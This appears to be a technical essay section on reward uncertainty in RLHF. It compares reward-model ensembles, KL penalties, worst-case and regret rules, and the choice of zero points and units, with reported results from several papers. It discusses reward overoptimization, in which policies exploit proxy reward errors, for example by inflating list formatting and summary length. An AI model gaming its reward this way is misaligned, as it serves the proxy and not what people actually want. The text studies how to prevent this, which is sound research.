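*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets $\theta$ equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$, so the developer does not have to choose a variance weight. This choice also gives a simple result that the paper does not spell out. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an average of the factors $e^{r_i/\beta}$. With equal weights on the models, this average is the harmonic mean for the pessimistic reward, the geometric mean for the mean score and the arithmetic mean for the optimistic reward.

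Setting the two coefficients equal is hard to justify as a form of caution, though, because doubt about the reward calls for a higher $\beta$ but a lower $\theta$. Raising $\beta$ would also raise $\theta$, which weakens the protection against disagreement within the ensemble. And a developer who removes the KL penalty, as several developers of reasoning models have done, would have to use the lowest score in the ensemble for every response.

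Earlier experiments also used very different values for $\theta$ and $\beta$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a variance weight of 0.5, which corresponds to $\theta = 1$, and a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$. Setting $\theta = \beta$ would have required a variance weight of 50, and the two responses in the table would then each score $-199$. With five models, a weight of 50 puts a response's penalized score below the lowest score any model gave it whenever the standard deviation of the five scores exceeds 0.04.

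The exact formula avoids such absurd scores, but at $\theta = 0.01$ it is almost the same as taking the lowest score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* reports no experiments with tied coefficients. It also allows $\theta$ to be some other multiple of $\beta$, but then the developer has to choose two numbers.

### What ensembles prevent

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five proxy models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human raters. The five proxy models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, but with different random seeds, which set the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data.

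With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$ and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward did not decline when the ensemble used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but with noisy labels it did decline when the ensemble used the mean.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

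In the same experiment, with noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew by a factor of about 2.5 as the policy optimized the mean score, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. Optimizing the mean alone had moved the policy towards responses that some models in the ensemble overrated.

Ensembles take extra memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

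### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

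The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but differed on the responses that optimization selects. For summaries, two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) gave the highest score to the same response out of 64 in 43% of cases if they had the same pretraining, and in 26% if they had different pretraining.

The table gives the results for summaries. The first column of figures shows how often a larger evaluation model preferred the best of 64 summaries to one from the initial policy. The other columns show the average reward that model gave after reinforcement learning. Both ensembles use the mean score.

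| Reward model | Win rate, best of 64, 3 billion parameters | Reward, 3 billion, $\beta = 0.01$ | Reward, 220 million, $\beta = 0.1$ | Reward, 220 million, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.73 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 2.36 | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 2.37 | −0.37 | −0.82 |

Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. But with the smallest reward models, lowering $\beta$ still made the summaries worse under every method.

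Extra caution made little difference. In the best-of-64 test with the largest models and different pretraining, responses chosen by the mean score won 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% for the lowest score. More cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out individual errors, which a multiplier decision maker does even when $\theta$ is infinite.

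Some errors persisted with every ensemble. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

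The exponential formula is translation invariant, so if every model overrates lists by 2, the effective reward also overrates them by 2 at any $\theta$. Rewards that treat lists correctly are outside the ensemble, so their reference probability is zero and the opponent can never choose them. Lowering $\theta$ penalizes disagreement among the models more heavily but doesn't correct an error they all share.

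A designer who suspects the problem can add a candidate reward function by hand, though this works only for errors that somebody has thought of. Suppose every model in the ensemble gives an answer a reward of 2, and the designer adds a candidate with a reference probability of 1% that gives it $-3$. The effective reward falls to 1.1 at $\theta = 1$ and to $-0.7$ at $\theta = 0.5$.

### Moving the scores themselves

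The Wasserstein method of Wang and colleagues starts from a single learned reward, which holds all the reference probability, and needs no list of alternatives. Under KL divergence, the opponent could not move to any other reward, because all the others have zero reference probability. Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores have to move, so the opponent can reach rewards that no model in an ensemble represents. For each prompt, the opponent may change the scores by a total of at most $\delta$, which is a hard limit, as in constraint preferences, rather than a penalty.

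The method minimizes worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case reward. The table compares the best policy under each objective for an example in which the proxy scores three responses 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Budget $\delta$ | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 3 | 47%, 40%, 13% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

At $\delta = 3$, the worst-case reward rule does not use the proxy's ranking, while the regret rule still favours the better-ranked responses. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule always does at least as well as the worst-case rule if the proxy ranks the responses correctly. For example, if the proxy's scores are exactly right, the regret rule's policy earns 0.79 and the worst-case rule's policy earns 0.60. The regret rule can do worse if the ranking is wrong. If the first response is really worth $-1$, the regret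 rule's policy earns $-0.15$ and the worst-case rule's policy earns $-0.07$.

Wang and colleagues show that a budget of $\delta$ on the total change in scores gives the same worst-case regret as allowing every score to be wrong by up to $\delta/2$ at once. A budget of 1 therefore also covers an error that affects many responses, such as an ensemble's shared error of overrating every list by 0.5.

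The training method adds a bonus to the proxy reward and uses no KL penalty. But it measures the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy and enlarges the budget as that divergence grows, so a reference policy still determines where the method relies on the proxy.

In their test, with a language model of half a billion parameters and five runs per method, this version reached the peak gold reward of 1.43 reported earlier. A version with a simpler bonus and a fixed budget reached 1.17. An ensemble reached 0.94 with the mean score and 1.00 with a variance penalty, both below the 1.27 of ordinary GRPO. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results, so the benefit of ensembles seems to depend on the setting. Wang and colleagues set the regret method's starting budget by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model, and used a stronger model to tune the other settings. A developer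 without a more trustworthy reward would have to guess these values.

### Choosing a zero point

Adding a constant $k$ to a candidate's returns does not change that candidate's ranking of policies, but it multiplies the candidate's reference weight in the exponential formula by $e^{-k/\theta}$. In the two-plan example at $\theta = 20$, adding 20 to both returns under $r_2$ switches the choice from B to A. Adding 10 also switches it, with A worth 6.8 and B worth 5.7, and about 4.1 is enough.

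*Inverse Reward Design* describes the problem for the hard worst case. If we set one action's reward to zero under every candidate reward function, the robot chooses that action unless another is better under all of them. We therefore need a meaningful zero point, and papers have proposed several.

- *Inverse Reward Design* tries three. One gives the initial state a value of zero, so that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Another gives zero to typical behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. The third subtracts a soft maximum over all possible paths, which adjusts for how much reward each candidate makes available.
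- Brown and colleagues measure returns relative to the demonstrator's policy.
- Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant that human comparisons leave open for each prompt makes the lowest or median score in an ensemble meaningless. They add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.
- Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" distribution of responses.
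- Regret sets the best policy under each candidate to zero, so any constant cancels.

Applying some of these ideas to the two plans at $\theta = 20$ gives the following values.

| What has a return of zero under each candidate | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the designer wrote | 4.0 | 4.9 | B |
| Plan B | −0.6 | 0.0 | B |
| Plan A | 0.0 | −3.4 | A |
| A coin flip between the plans | 0.5 | −1.4 | A |
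| The better plan for that candidate | −4.2 | −4.6 | A |

The method chooses whichever plan serves as the baseline, because that plan's return is then certain and the opponent cannot make it worse. A baseline therefore makes sense only if the designer would accept it as the system's default. Similarly, Chi and colleagues show that the method pulls the policy towards the calibration distribution when the system learns cautiously from a fixed set of comparisons.

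Regret has no built-in default, but it makes a plan's value depend on which other plans are available. Adding a third plan that does very well under $r_2$ would increase the regret of both A and B under that candidate and could change which of them the rule prefers.

The zero point must be chosen more carefully when the opponent acts on each response, because a constant that varies across prompts then changes a candidate's effective weight separately for each prompt. Under the whole-policy rule, only the constant's average over prompts matters.

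### Choosing a unit

The unit of each candidate reward function also matters. The next table shows what happens when both returns under $r_2$ are multiplied by a constant while $r_1$ and $\theta = 20$ stay the same.

| Returns under $r_2$ | Opponent's probability for $r_2$ against A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 23% | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| As written | 33% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Doubled | 58% | −5.0 | 5.3 |

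Expected utility also depends on relative units, since doubling $r_2$ doubles its influence on the average. Under the multiplier rule, units have a second effect, because the opponent shifts more probability to a candidate with larger losses.

Rewards learned from human comparisons share the unit of the Bradley–Terry model, so the models in an ensemble are comparable if they were trained on choices from similar raters. But the unit measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much is at stake. For example, a spelling mistake can produce a larger difference in reward than a dangerous medical answer does, if nearly everyone prefers the correct spelling but people disagree about which of two medical answers is dangerous.

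Another option is to rescale each candidate so that the gap between its best and worst policy is 1. This prevents a candidate from dominating just because someone wrote it with large numbers, but it erases real differences in stakes. In the two-plan example, A is better by 5 under $r_1$ and worse by 24 under $r_2$. After rescaling, these differences count equally, and an expected-value maximizer would choose A until the probability of $r_2$ reached 50%, rather than 17% without rescaling.

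Neither method determines how to weigh a gain under one candidate reward function against a loss under another. The designer makes that value judgement, either explicitly or by accident.

### Can preference data set theta?

Anderson and colleagues' detection-error method chooses $\theta$ so that the feared model is hard to distinguish from the reference. Human comparisons seem to allow a similar choice of $\theta$ for rewards. Suppose that, for some kind of comparison, $r_1$ predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time and $r_2$ predicts 50%. A statistician deciding which candidate produced the data would be wrong about 11% of the time after 25 comparisons, and less than 1% of the time after 100.

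These comparisons are evidence about which candidate fits better, so the designer would naturally use them to update the reference probabilities by Bayes' rule. With enough data, $r_2$ becomes so unlikely that the opponent incurs a high penalty for putting much weight on it, even if $\theta$ stays the same. Raising $\theta$ because of the same comparisons would count them twice.

The method that Chi and colleagues describe comes closest to pricing departures by how badly they fit preference data. It chooses the reward that minimizes

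$$\ell(r) + \alpha J^*(r),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices and $J^*(r)$ is the best KL-regularized value that any policy achieves under $r$. The system then optimizes its policy for that reward. In effect, an opponent lowers the reward on offer and pays $1/\alpha$ for each unit of log-likelihood lost.

This is close to the multiplier rule, although Chi and colleagues do not make the comparison. If the candidates start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each one a reference probability proportional to $e^{-\ell(r_i)}$. Moving all the probability to $r_i$ then incurs a penalty of $\theta\,\ell(r_i)$ plus a constant, so $\theta$ corresponds to $1/\alpha$. Unlike the multiplier rule's opponent, this one must choose a single reward and moves before the agent. The designer still chooses the penalty weight, $1/\alpha$.

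Comparisons therefore help to set $q$, while $\theta$ has to reflect any remaining doubt about $q$. For example, the raters might share a bias, or the Bradley–Terry model might describe their choices badly. More comparisons of the same kind reveal little about a shared bias. They also cannot distinguish between candidates that predict the same choices, such as rewards that differ only in the value they assign to lava when no comparison includes it.

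A designer can instead choose $\theta$ by working backwards from a decision with a known right answer. In the two-plan example, a designer who is sure plan B is right needs a $\theta$ below about 26. That figure depends on the zero points and units of the returns. If plan B's return is set to zero under both candidate reward functions, the limit is about 24.5.
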